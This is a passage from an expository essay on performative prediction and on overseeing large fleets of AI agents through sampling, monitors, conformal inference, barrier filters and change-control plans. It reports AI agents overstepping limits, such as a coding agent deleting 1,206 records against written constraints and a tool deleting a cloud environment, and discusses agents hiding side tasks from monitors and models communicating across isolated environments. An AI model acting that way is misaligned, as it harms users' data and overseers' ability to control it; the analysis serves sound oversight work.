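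An update that moves the model a fraction s of the way to the fully retrained one multiplies the deviation by 1 − s(1 − e). If e is below 1, a small enough s always brings this factor between −1 and 1, so the deviation shrinks. If e is above 1, the factor is greater than 1 for every s, so smaller steps only slow the deviation's growth.

### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any start, if

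ε < γ/β.

The three numbers measure different things.

- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the average distance by which someone would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how abruptly the loss changes. Moving a data point, or the model, by some distance changes the gradient of the loss by at most β times that distance.
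- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature the loss has in any direction. A loss with a positive γ is shaped like a bowl with no flat parts.

Suppose the operator replaces the deployed model with another at a distance d. The data shift by at most εd, which changes the gradient by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. If this is less than d, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point. In the example, the squared error has β = γ = 2 and the sensitivity is ε = |e|, so the condition holds when e is between −1 and 1.

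Dropping any one of these assumptions can prevent convergence. Without strong convexity, even a tiny influence of the model on the data can prevent it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of the loss yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the outcome y is εθ for some small positive ε. If y is slightly positive, the best θ is −1. This makes y slightly negative, so the best θ becomes 1, and retraining alternates between the two values forever.

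Limited sensitivity also rules out sudden jumps in the response. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one-half and 0 otherwise, retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1, and no stable forecast exists. Such jumps can arise whenever someone acts on a cutoff, as when a bank refuses every applicant above a certain risk.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With large but finite samples and a stricter limit on ε, Perdomo and colleagues show that the model very probably reaches a small region around the stable model and stays there, rather than settling at a single point.

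### A stable model need not be a good one

At e = 0.5, the bank's stable forecast is 20 defaults per 100 loans, and exactly 20 borrowers default. If the bank had forecast no defaults and charged everyone its lowest rate, only 10 would have defaulted. The forecast doubled the number of defaults, but if the bank checked it against its own records, it would find only that the forecast was accurate.

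A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produced. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close together when ε is small, provided the loss is strongly convex and changes gradually with the data. But even when a model's influence on the data is weak enough for retraining to converge, retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models converge to the model with the highest loss.

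For example, suppose a program chooses the number of buses, x, that a company runs, and the company's profit is zx − ½x², where z is demand. Demand is 0.8x, because frequent buses attract passengers. For any fixed z, profit is highest when x = z. With 10 buses, the company earns 30 and the program observes a demand of 8. It calculates that 8 buses would earn 32 at that demand, but after the cut demand falls to 6.4 and the company earns 19.2. The program then keeps cutting the service by a fifth. Each cut is the best response to the latest data, and the sequence meets the convergence condition, but it converges to running no buses, which earns less than any other plan.

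Even an optimal model may be undesirable, because the loss measures only prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. If the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + t, the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2t. The stable forecast is 75 per cent, which matches the true chance. The optimal forecast is about 83 per cent, although heads then comes up only 77 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A lender that optimised its forecasts in this way might gain accuracy by pushing likely defaulters into default.

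### Strong influence and chaos

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several predictors whose forecasts affect the same outcome, such as hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading. In their model, each predictor's forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction with its own strength, and these strengths add up to a collective influence L. The predictors repeatedly adjust their models to reduce their errors, with learning rate η.

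There is one stable set of models, which is also optimal, and the predictors reach it if their learning rates are small enough. But Piliouras and Yu prove that, for any fixed learning rate, chaos occurs once L is large enough. Either one very influential predictor or many weak ones can cause it. The system could therefore become chaotic because more predictors joined, even if the existing ones stayed as cautious as before.

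In their simulation, the model is a single weight whose stable value is 0.7. Their formula implies that each step multiplies a small deviation from this value by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.05, the multiplier falls below −1 when L exceeds about 8.5, so small deviations grow. At L = 14, the weight and the prediction error moved chaotically, even when the predictors estimated their gradients from random samples. By this formula, a learning rate below about 0.032 would make nearby weights return to the stable value at L = 14.

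The proof is for predictors that all start from the same model and have the same learning rate. The kind of chaos it establishes guarantees irregular motion only from some starting points, and those points could be rare.

### When finding a stable model is hard

Half updates reached an equilibrium that full updates missed, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that no efficient method is likely to find a stable model in every case. Retraining converges when ρ, the paper's symbol for εβ/γ, is below 1. When ρ is just above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. For a tolerance of 0.001, the hard cases include some with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

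They also proved that any method that learns about the world only by retraining will sometimes need exponentially many rounds. Efficient methods exist for values of ρ very slightly above 1, but this range shrinks as the required precision increases.

The problem remains hard even if the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model, as in the example with e. The difficulty arises when the model's numbers must stay within limits, such as between 0 and 1. A method then has to work out which numbers end up at a limit, and each added number multiplies the possible combinations. Without limits, the equilibrium is the solution of a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Like the results on games, this result concerns the worst cases, and many real models may be easier.

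### Stability on average

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) avoids the difficulty by accepting a weaker form of stability. The operator keeps every model from T rounds of learning and picks one at random for each prediction. If the learning rule has low regret, this mixture is stable on average, meaning that no fixed model would have an expected loss more than regret/T below the mixture's on the data the mixture produces. For convex losses, ordinary gradient descent shrinks this margin at least as fast as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

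The result needs no assumption about how people respond, so it holds even when their response jumps suddenly. In one example, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and each forecast after the first is the average of all past outcomes. If the first forecast is 1, the first eight forecasts are 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. The forecasts approach 0.5 while the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. In hindsight, no fixed forecast would have done much better on those outcomes.

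However, no individual forecast is stable. If the operator stopped learning and always forecast 0.5, the outcome would be 0 every time, and retraining on the new data would move the forecast to 0. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single model, including the last one in a run. It resembles the results on zero-sum games, where average play approaches a Nash equilibrium while the players keep changing their strategies.

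The guarantee is also weak evidence of quality, because it compares the mixture with other models on the data that the mixture produced. The bus company's decline would therefore satisfy it. Randomising could also give two identical loan applicants different forecasts.

### What survives strong feedback

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) is more optimistic about retraining. In his main example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Part of the watch time depends on the prediction and part on the video's quality, which the model doesn't affect. Hardt calls this second part the stable signal, which is the 10 in the earlier example.

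Hardt adds a penalty of δ × forecast² to the squared error, which divides each new forecast by 1 + δ. The rule becomes

next forecast = (10 + e × forecast)/(1 + δ),

and it converges whenever the size of e is less than 1 + δ. At e = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecasts approach 33.3 instead of growing without limit.

But the model has settled on a wrong number, because a forecast of 33.3 produces an outcome of 50. The comparison between items is still right. A video with a stable signal of 20 would get a forecast of 66.7, twice as high as the other, which is enough for a platform that only needs to rank them. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 per cent on a platform's ranking and 10 per cent on an item's quality, and retraining would still settle on quality eventually. If the platform rescales its model to a fixed size after every round instead of adding a penalty, a measure of the angle between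 the model and the stable signal shrinks by at least a tenth each time, so about 22 rounds are enough to reduce it to a tenth of its starting value.

This depends on all items responding equally to promotion. When they don't, Hardt's formula has the forecast settle at signal/(1 + δ − e), where each item has its own e. With δ = 0.5, a video with a signal of 12 and an e of 1 gets a forecast of 24, while a worse video with a signal of 10 and an e of 1.3 gets 50. Retraining would then put the worse video first because it responds more to promotion. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that penalties strong enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

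Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three consecutive models, even if retraining diverges. At e = −1.2 the first forecasts are 0, 10 and −2, so they change by 10 and then by −12. The ratio of the second change to the first is e, which the operator can use to calculate the equilibrium of 4.55 and forecast it directly. The method works only if nothing else changes between the three rounds.

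### When the world also drifts

Data usually also change for reasons other than the deployed model, such as the seasons or new policies. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) combines both kinds of change. A share 1 − α of the data responds to the model, and the remaining share α comes from a distribution that changes independently of it.

Retraining is easier to stabilise when a share α of the data comes from outside the model's influence, because the condition becomes (1 − α)ε < γ/β. If half the data come from outside, the model's influence can be twice as strong and still meet the condition. But the stable model now changes over time, and retraining can only follow it. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess loss in terms of how far the stable model moves.

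Feedback can increase the error of an out-of-date forecast. Suppose the 10 in the earlier example rises by 1 every round and each forecast is one round out of date. With no feedback, the forecast falls short by 1. At e = 0.5, the forecast's own effect adds to the rise, so the outcome eventually climbs by 2 per round and the forecast falls short by 2.

Hardt's theory predicts that if the outside changes repeat, and the feedback is weak enough or the penalty large enough, the forecasts will approach a cycle with the same period, whatever model the operator started from. If the outside changes follow no pattern, the influence of the starting model still fades, but the forecasts may never settle.

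### Training on generated text

Developers of language models face the same feedback when they train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt treats real text as the stable signal. If a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the current model and the rest is real, the new model's word probabilities are

(1 − λ) × real probabilities + λ × current model's probabilities.

Each round of retraining multiplies the model's deviation from real text by λ. With 90 per cent generated text, the deviation falls to about a tenth of its initial size after 22 rounds.

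Developers often keep old data instead of replacing it, which makes this correction much slower. If every round adds one part real text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool, the pool's deviation from real text after t rounds falls roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1). Reducing the deviation to a tenth then takes about ten billion times as many rounds. The slowdown matters if the original pool matched real text poorly, since a pool that already matches it has no deviation to correct.

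With no real text, λ is 1 and the model in Hardt's equations never changes. But in experiments on such loops, models can degenerate, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024), among others, studied as "model collapse". The equations leave out at least part of this effect because they assume unlimited samples. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain phrase. A sample of 1,000 sentences will lack it about 37 per cent of the time, and a model that exactly matched such a sample would never produce the phrase again unless fresh real text reintroduced it.

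Hardt cites earlier studies in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised the loop, and these support the general direction of his result. His theory sets no minimum share of real text, because any fixed share above zero is enough with unlimited samples. A developer with finite samples needs a larger share and has to know which text is real. If the "real" text includes unlabelled generated text, λ is higher than the developer thinks.

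### How strong is the influence in practice?

The theory depends on the strength of the feedback, ε, and the evidence about how strong it is is much weaker than the mathematics. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people, about 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. The simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk by changing three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, without affecting whether they defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Gradient descent also converged when ε was small, although none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for convergence, so that condition can be stricter than necessary.

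Lee and Zrnic ran a similar simulation with the credit records of 30,000 people and added a group who didn't respond to the model. When this group's features changed at random every round, the retrained model stayed closer to the moving stable model if the group's share of the data shrank quickly. A larger share helped when the features stayed fixed. Both simulations used real records, but the researchers chose how strongly people would respond, so we can't infer from the results how strongly real borrowers do.

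Evidence from deployed systems is harder to interpret. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools as evidence that pupils' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff for extra help, but don't give the size of the jump. For recommendations, Hardt's split of 90 and 10 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement. In policing, even the direction of the feedback is uncertain, because patrols sent to a predicted hotspot may lower the next forecast by deterring crime or raise it by recording more offences there.

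An operator could measure the influence by experiment. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that uses two slightly different models in each round, and they suggest giving one to each half of the population. If the bank forecast 10 defaults per 100 loans for one random half of its borrowers and 12 for the other, and observed 15 and 16, e would be about 0.5. Both halves experience the same outside changes, so drift would not distort the comparison. The method works less well on a road, where drivers who see one forecast also meet the traffic caused by the other.

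## Checking a learning system too large to watch

AI agents are programs that receive a task in words and choose their own steps towards it. A company that runs thousands of them may never learn whether a particular step was sound, whereas a bank that tries two forecasts on its borrowers eventually learns who repaid. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the busiest internal platform of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's figure of more than a billion agent decisions for that month, or roughly a thousand per agent per day.

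Employees can't read everything their own agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to do so. We also have no reason to expect the agents' behaviour to settle, because Anthropic keeps replacing its models and the agents work on software that other agents use. Statistics, control engineering and medical regulation offer some guarantees that don't depend on the system settling, but each involves a trade-off.

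Anthropic uses an automated monitor to screen every action before it runs. In August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million.

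It is unclear how much computing power this monitoring takes. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week, and 12 per cent of that used for research carried out by AI itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the same figures for safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work.

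The share of blocked actions also doesn't measure the failure rate, because a monitor that blocked 21,000 harmless actions and missed every harmful one would produce the same share. To find out what the monitor misses, someone has to examine actions it let through.

### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a fraction p of all actions are failures of some kind, and an inspector examines n actions at random. If the checks are independent, the chance of finding no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

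n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p.

The last column of the table shows how long the checks would take at 50 a week, the rate at which Anthropic's monitors refer cases to people.

| Failure rate | Failures in a billion actions | Checks needed | Time at 50 checks a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 299 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 2,995 | 14 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 29,956 | 11.5 years |
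| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 3 million | about 1,150 years |

The number of checks needed depends on the failure rate and hardly at all on the total number of actions, so about 30,000 checks would work as well for ten billion actions as for one billion. But someone who checks 30,000 actions and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and there could still be almost 100,000 failures in a month like August.

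Measuring the failure rate takes far more work than finding one failure. To estimate the rate to within about 10 per cent of its value, an inspector needs to find nearly 400 failures. If 1 check in 10,000 finds a failure, that takes almost four million checks.

The monitors select the highest-priority cases for the 50 transcripts that reach people at Anthropic, so each is more likely to contain a failure than a random transcript. But nobody can calculate an overall failure rate from them, and they are unlikely to reveal a kind of failure that the monitors don't recognise.

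The formula also assumes that inspectors will notice any failure they look at. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had agents attempt a second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect this. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. If the checker notices half of the failures it examines, the company needs 60,000 checks instead of 30,000. If the company then upgrades its agents and the checker notices only a tenth, the company needs 300,000. Meanwhile the number of alarms would fall, which could look like an improvement.

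False alarms also take time to investigate. Suppose a checker catches half of all failures and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. In a million actions with 100 failures, it raises 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (2026) describes a survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor. Respondents most often said that false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal activity were holding back monitoring for unusual behaviour. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents. Just over half typically needed at least four hours to investigate and deal with an anomaly of any kind, during which Anthropic's agents, at their current pace, would make more than five million decisions.

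Software engineers have worked with systems like this for years. The engineer who blogs as nelhage recommends treating the strange errors that web applications report from users' browsers as a statistical problem. The team groups similar errors and investigates only those that are common or becoming more common, because by the time anyone has traced one error, three new ones have arrived. This works well when each error does little harm, but a team can't wait for a kind of failure to become common if even one instance would be intolerable.

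### Change after the sample, and failures that come together

A sample describes the system as it was when the sample was taken. Suppose a company spreads 30,000 checks evenly over a month but installs a new version of its agents every week. Each version gets about 7,500 checks, and if all of them are clean, the company can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,500. To get the assurance of 30,000 checks for every version, it needs 30,000 checks a week, or more than 1.5 million a year.

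Faster development makes the problem worse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If this meant that new versions came out twice as often, an evaluator who could run only a fixed number of checks a year would run half as many on each version.

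A company might reasonably assume that a small update barely changes the failure rate, and so pool the results from several versions. Its assurance then depends on that assumption as well as on the sample. A sample of actions would also not reveal a slow variable moving towards a threshold, as the forest's branches moved towards one while the budworm was still rare.

Failures can also be correlated, because agents that are copies of one model share its weaknesses. A certain file or instruction may lead all of them to make the same mistake. The agents can influence one another too. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, including models communicating across environments meant to be isolated from one another.

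Suppose one agent in 10,000 fails at everything it does. The share of failed actions is still 1 in 10,000. But if an inspector checks 30 actions from each of 1,000 agents, the chance of finding a failure is only about 9.5 per cent, because the 29 extra checks on each agent add nothing. Checking one action from each of 30,000 agents would bring the chance back to 95 per cent.

When the correlation is weaker, survey statisticians use a correction. If the inspector takes m checks from each agent and the correlation between their results is ρ, then for estimating an average the sample is worth

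n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent checks. With 30 checks per agent and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 checks are worth about 7,700.

Spreading the checks over more agents does not help if all the agents fail at once. If something causes every agent to fail in every action on one day in 10,000, the long-run failure rate is again 1 in 10,000. But 30,000 checks on an ordinary day will find no failures, however carefully the inspector chooses them. The checks would have to cover 30,000 different days, or 82 years, to have a 95 per cent chance of including a bad day. On a bad day, the agents would fail about 32 million times. The company needs to know what could make the agents all fail together, and it can learn more about that by exposing test agents to bad files and instructions than by sampling ordinary days.

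### A feedback loop for the error rate

Sampling measures an error rate but leaves someone else to correct it, whereas adaptive conformal inference corrects one automatically. Gibbs and Candès (2021) devised the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for forecasts that come with a range, such as "this job will change between 28 and 52 files". An overseer could use such ranges to decide which jobs to investigate.

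The older, non-adaptive method sets the width of the range from past errors. Suppose the forecast for a job is 40 files, and the overseer has sorted the errors of the last 100 forecasts by size. If the 90th smallest error is 12 files, a margin of 12 files either side of each forecast would have covered 90 of those jobs, so the range for the new job is 28 to 52. Ranges set this way will cover about 90 per cent of future jobs if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order in time makes no difference. If the agents start to edit more files, this condition fails and the ranges become too narrow.

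Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed 10 per cent with an adjustable level. The range covers a share of past errors equal to 1 minus the level, so a lower level gives a wider range. After each outcome, the program applies the update

next level = level + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and widens the next range. A hit raises the level by 0.001 and narrows the range slightly. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

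This is negative feedback. The level may never settle, but it stays bounded. If it falls below 0, the program gives an unlimited range, which can't miss, so the level rises. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Since each update is smaller than γ, the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

final level = starting level + γ × (T × target − number of misses).

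Because the final level is confined to a narrow range, the number of misses can't be far from T × target. Gibbs and Candès write the result as

|miss rate − target| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting level. With a starting level of 0.1, a step of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the right-hand side is 0.91/100, or 0.0091. The miss rate is then within about 0.9 percentage points of 10 per cent, whatever the data do. Even an opponent who chose every outcome to cause trouble could not push it further away.

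The sum also shows that there can be at most 11 misses too many in 10,000 steps, because the level can't fall more than 0.11 below its starting value. There can be up to 91 too few, so the number of misses lies between 909 and 1,011.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily swings in the prices of 12 stocks. They showed four on which the non-adaptive method had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well on all 12. Over two-year periods, its miss rate varied no more than one would expect if each day had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss. With their step of 0.005, the theorem alone would allow the miss rate over 500 trading days to be off by as much as 40 percentage points, so the good result reflects how share prices behave as well as how the method works.

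### What the average conceals

The bound applies to the average miss rate over time and barely constrains the rate at any particular moment. Suppose the first 400 ranges all contain the outcome. The level rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the ranges narrow until they cover only half of past errors. If the agents then change their behaviour, the next 56 ranges could all miss before the level falls below 0 and the program gives an unlimited range. The miss rate over all 456 steps would be 12.3 per cent, which looks tolerable to someone who sees only the total.

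Useless ranges can also satisfy the guarantee. A program that uses no data could repeatedly give nine unlimited ranges and then an empty one, and it would miss exactly 10 per cent of the time. A larger step moves the method toward such ranges. With γ = 0.1, the bound after 10,000 steps tightens to 0.1 percentage points, but two misses at the start lower the level to −0.08, which makes the next eight ranges unlimited. Anyone who relies on the miss rate should therefore also record how wide the ranges were.

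The average is also taken over all jobs together, so if a tenth of them involve databases, the ranges could miss every database job and no others.

For a company with many agents, the most serious difficulty may be that the program needs the outcome after every forecast. It can count the files a job changed, but it can't count harm unless somebody has judged what was harmful. People see about 50 cases a week, so an adjustment based on their judgements would be slow. The company could use an automated judge instead, but the guarantee would then apply to what the judge counts as a miss.

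Delay weakens the bound in the same way it destabilised orders in the beer game. If the program learns each outcome 50 steps late, it keeps using ranges that it would otherwise have widened already. In the example with 10,000 steps, the largest possible excess of misses rises from 11 to about 56.

A large step size follows sudden changes and a small one gives steadier ranges, so later work tries to improve on using a single fixed step. Gibbs and Candès's *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists this among several extensions and describes the original guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

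Also in 2025, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani generalized the idea as gradient equilibrium. A learning program meets this condition if the gradients of its losses average out to zero over a long run, even if the program's state never settles. For forecasts scored by squared error, this means that the forecasts are eventually neither too high nor too low on average. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size can achieve gradient equilibrium on any data if the losses meet fairly mild conditions.

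### Keeping the state inside a barrier

A guarantee about average behavior is of little use when a single excursion does lasting damage. A barrier condition is a stronger guarantee because it keeps the system inside a bounded set the designer chose.

Let h be a number calculated from the state that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. The condition is that at every step

next h ≥ (1 − a) × h,

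where a is a fixed number above 0 and no greater than 1. If h starts at zero or more, this keeps it there. We can think of h as the room that is left, in which case the condition says that one step may use up at most a fraction a of it. For systems that change continuously, the condition is that the rate of change of h must be at least −a × h. The basic idea goes back to a theorem that the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Loosely, a system stays inside a region if, everywhere on the edge, its motion points inwards or along the edge.

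Suppose agents propose changes to a company's software and the company wants no more than 1,000 unreviewed changes to be outstanding at the end of any hour. Reviewers clear 100 an hour. If x is the number outstanding, then h = 1,000 − x. With a = 0.5, a filter can allow up to

100 + 0.5 × (1,000 − x)

new changes in the next hour, and it refuses the rest.

| Hour | Outstanding at start | Requested | Most allowed | Made | Outstanding at end |
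| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 600 | 350 | 350 | 750 |
| 3 | 750 | 600 | 225 | 225 | 875 |
| 4 | 875 | 600 | 162 | 162 | 937 |
| 5 | 937 | 50 | 131 | 50 | 887 |
| 6 | 887 | 0 | 156 | 0 | 787 |

The filter has no target for the number of unreviewed changes. It does nothing when the agents request few changes, as in hours 1, 5 and 6. The number varies with what the agents request, which nobody has to predict. Even if the agents learned new habits every hour or became different programs, there would never be more than 1,000 unreviewed changes at the end of an hour.

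But the guarantee requires a model of everything else that affects x. The calculation assumed that reviewers clear 100 changes an hour. With 990 outstanding, the filter would allow 105 more, and if the reviewers then cleared only 60, the total would be 1,035. If the filter instead used the slowest plausible review rate, say 60, it would allow 65 more, and the total would be 995. The agents would then get less done than they could have whenever the reviewers were faster.

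It also requires a measurable state. If agents can make unrecorded changes, x is wrong and so is the limit. Help Net Security quotes a software company's security chief on how hard it is to audit an agent that was active for only 30 seconds. A security team may see the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent produced it. A filter on the total works without identifying the agent that requested each change, but every change has to pass through it.

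Finally, the filter must be able to refuse enough changes to keep the number outstanding below the limit. Suppose employees make 150 changes an hour that it can't refuse, while reviewers clear 100. Even if the filter blocks every change from agents, the number outstanding grows by 50 an hour, and from 900 it passes the limit in the third hour. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes a related limit on what an overseer with too few kinds of response can control.

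If a system can't stop at once, its safe region is smaller than the set of states where nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling at speed v that can brake at a rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A car 30 metres from a wall at that speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it has already left the safe region because the driver can no longer stop in time. An agent's job may be like this if stopping it halfway would leave a database only partly updated. The filter then has to count all the changes the job still has to make, much as a good player in the beer game counts the beer already on order.

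In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) cite a relative of this method, the predictive safety filter, as evidence that control theory can already protect some AI systems. The filter uses a model to predict several steps ahead, and overrides a proposed action if it can't find a safe way to continue after it. They add that such methods don't transfer to AI in general, partly because control engineers usually start from explicit equations, which neural networks don't supply. They note that replacing the AI with a conventional system whenever it crosses a safety threshold is more widely applicable, but restricts what the AI can do.

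The hardest part for a company is choosing h. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who was building a database application with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, although he had written his key constraints in capital letters. Huang argues that people authorise individual operations while harm builds up over a sequence of them. A limit on the running total of deletions would have addressed this. With a limit of 50 records a day, the agent would have had to stop at 50, whatever its reasons.

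In another of Huang's cases, an Amazon coding tool decided to delete and recreate a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. A filter that counted this as one operation would have let it through. To catch it, the company would need to weight actions by their consequences, which somebody has to estimate beforehand. If the filter counts changes but ignores their size, agents may also learn to make fewer, larger changes because they get more done that way, and a limit of 1,000 changes would gradually permit more than its designers intended.

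### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also limit how a system may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, before their makers can sell them. A maker normally has to apply again to change a device significantly, which is awkward for software that could improve every few months as new data arrive. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

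The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI software, which it issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts.

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends. It explains whether people or software will put them into effect, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately.
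- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the results that a new version must achieve before release.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and considers how the changes might affect one another.

The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. For example, a program that detects bleeding in brain scans could learn from scans from a new type of scanner if its plan provides for this, but it could not start to diagnose tumours.

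The tests in the protocol need careful design because small changes add up. Suppose a program detects 95 per cent of bleeds, and its plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point worse than the one before. After ten updates, it could be down to 85 per cent without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, or a comparison with the original version, prevents this.

A subtler problem is that repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the maker tests 20 of them with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The maker can reduce this risk by using fresh test data or limiting the number of attempts.

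It is hard to say how many authorised devices keep learning in use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI software it had authorised up to then typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result every time for the same input. By 2025 the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,000 entries, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, keep learning after sale. The plans can cover automatic updates, but they fit most naturally with a series of locked versions, each of which the maker trains and tests before release. Because the software doesn't change between updates, a sample of its results stays valid until the version or the patients change.

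A company could adopt a similar plan for its agents, which might allow a new model version or a larger budget after certain tests and require a fresh review before agents get access to a new kind of system. It would be wise to introduce each change gradually, as nelhage recommends for software whose failures nobody can foresee. If Anthropic gave a new version to 1 per cent of its 30,000 agents, those 300 agents would take over 300,000 actions on the first day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 actions would happen about 32 times, and the other 99 per cent of agents would be unaffected. The company would still have to notice the failures. The trial would miss any problem that appears only when many agents run the new version and react to one another, just as the collective influence of many forecasters produced chaos that a few cautious ones did not.

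Such a plan covers only the changes the company makes on purpose. Agents that keep notes between jobs or write tools for one another can change without a new release, and some critics argue that no scheme of control can work if such changes go unmonitored. The plan can cover some of these changes if the company erases the agents' notes after each job and reviews new tools before other agents can use them. But erasing the notes discards some of what the agents had learned, and reviewing the tools gives the reviewers more to read.

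## The argument that unmonitored change defeats control

Some critics think that the changes a system makes to itself would eventually defeat every method of control, even one run by a highly capable AI. Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety research projects, developed this argument from the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry. They call it Substrate Needs Convergence, where "substrate" means the material a system is made from. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short summary by its proponents, concludes that general AI would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, and that the only safe option is not to build it.

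### What the terms cover

Ellen warns in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* (2025) that people who reason quickly about these subjects may mix up different meanings of the words. By "control" he means a feedback loop in which a machine senses and models its surroundings, simulates the effects of its actions, compares those effects with reference values, and corrects them. An AI with good goals could still lack control in this sense if its factories had harmful side effects that it didn't detect.

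He uses "general AI" to mean machinery that learns and needs no people to run it, repair it or make its replacement parts. *Limits to Control* calls this "fully autonomous AI" and adds that it needs no other organic life either. The machinery includes the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that keep it going, so a fully automated economy would qualify.

The argument doesn't cover today's AI agents, which depend on people for chips, electricity and buildings. It also mostly excludes bioengineered creatures that did the same work, because their bodies would need roughly the same conditions as ours.

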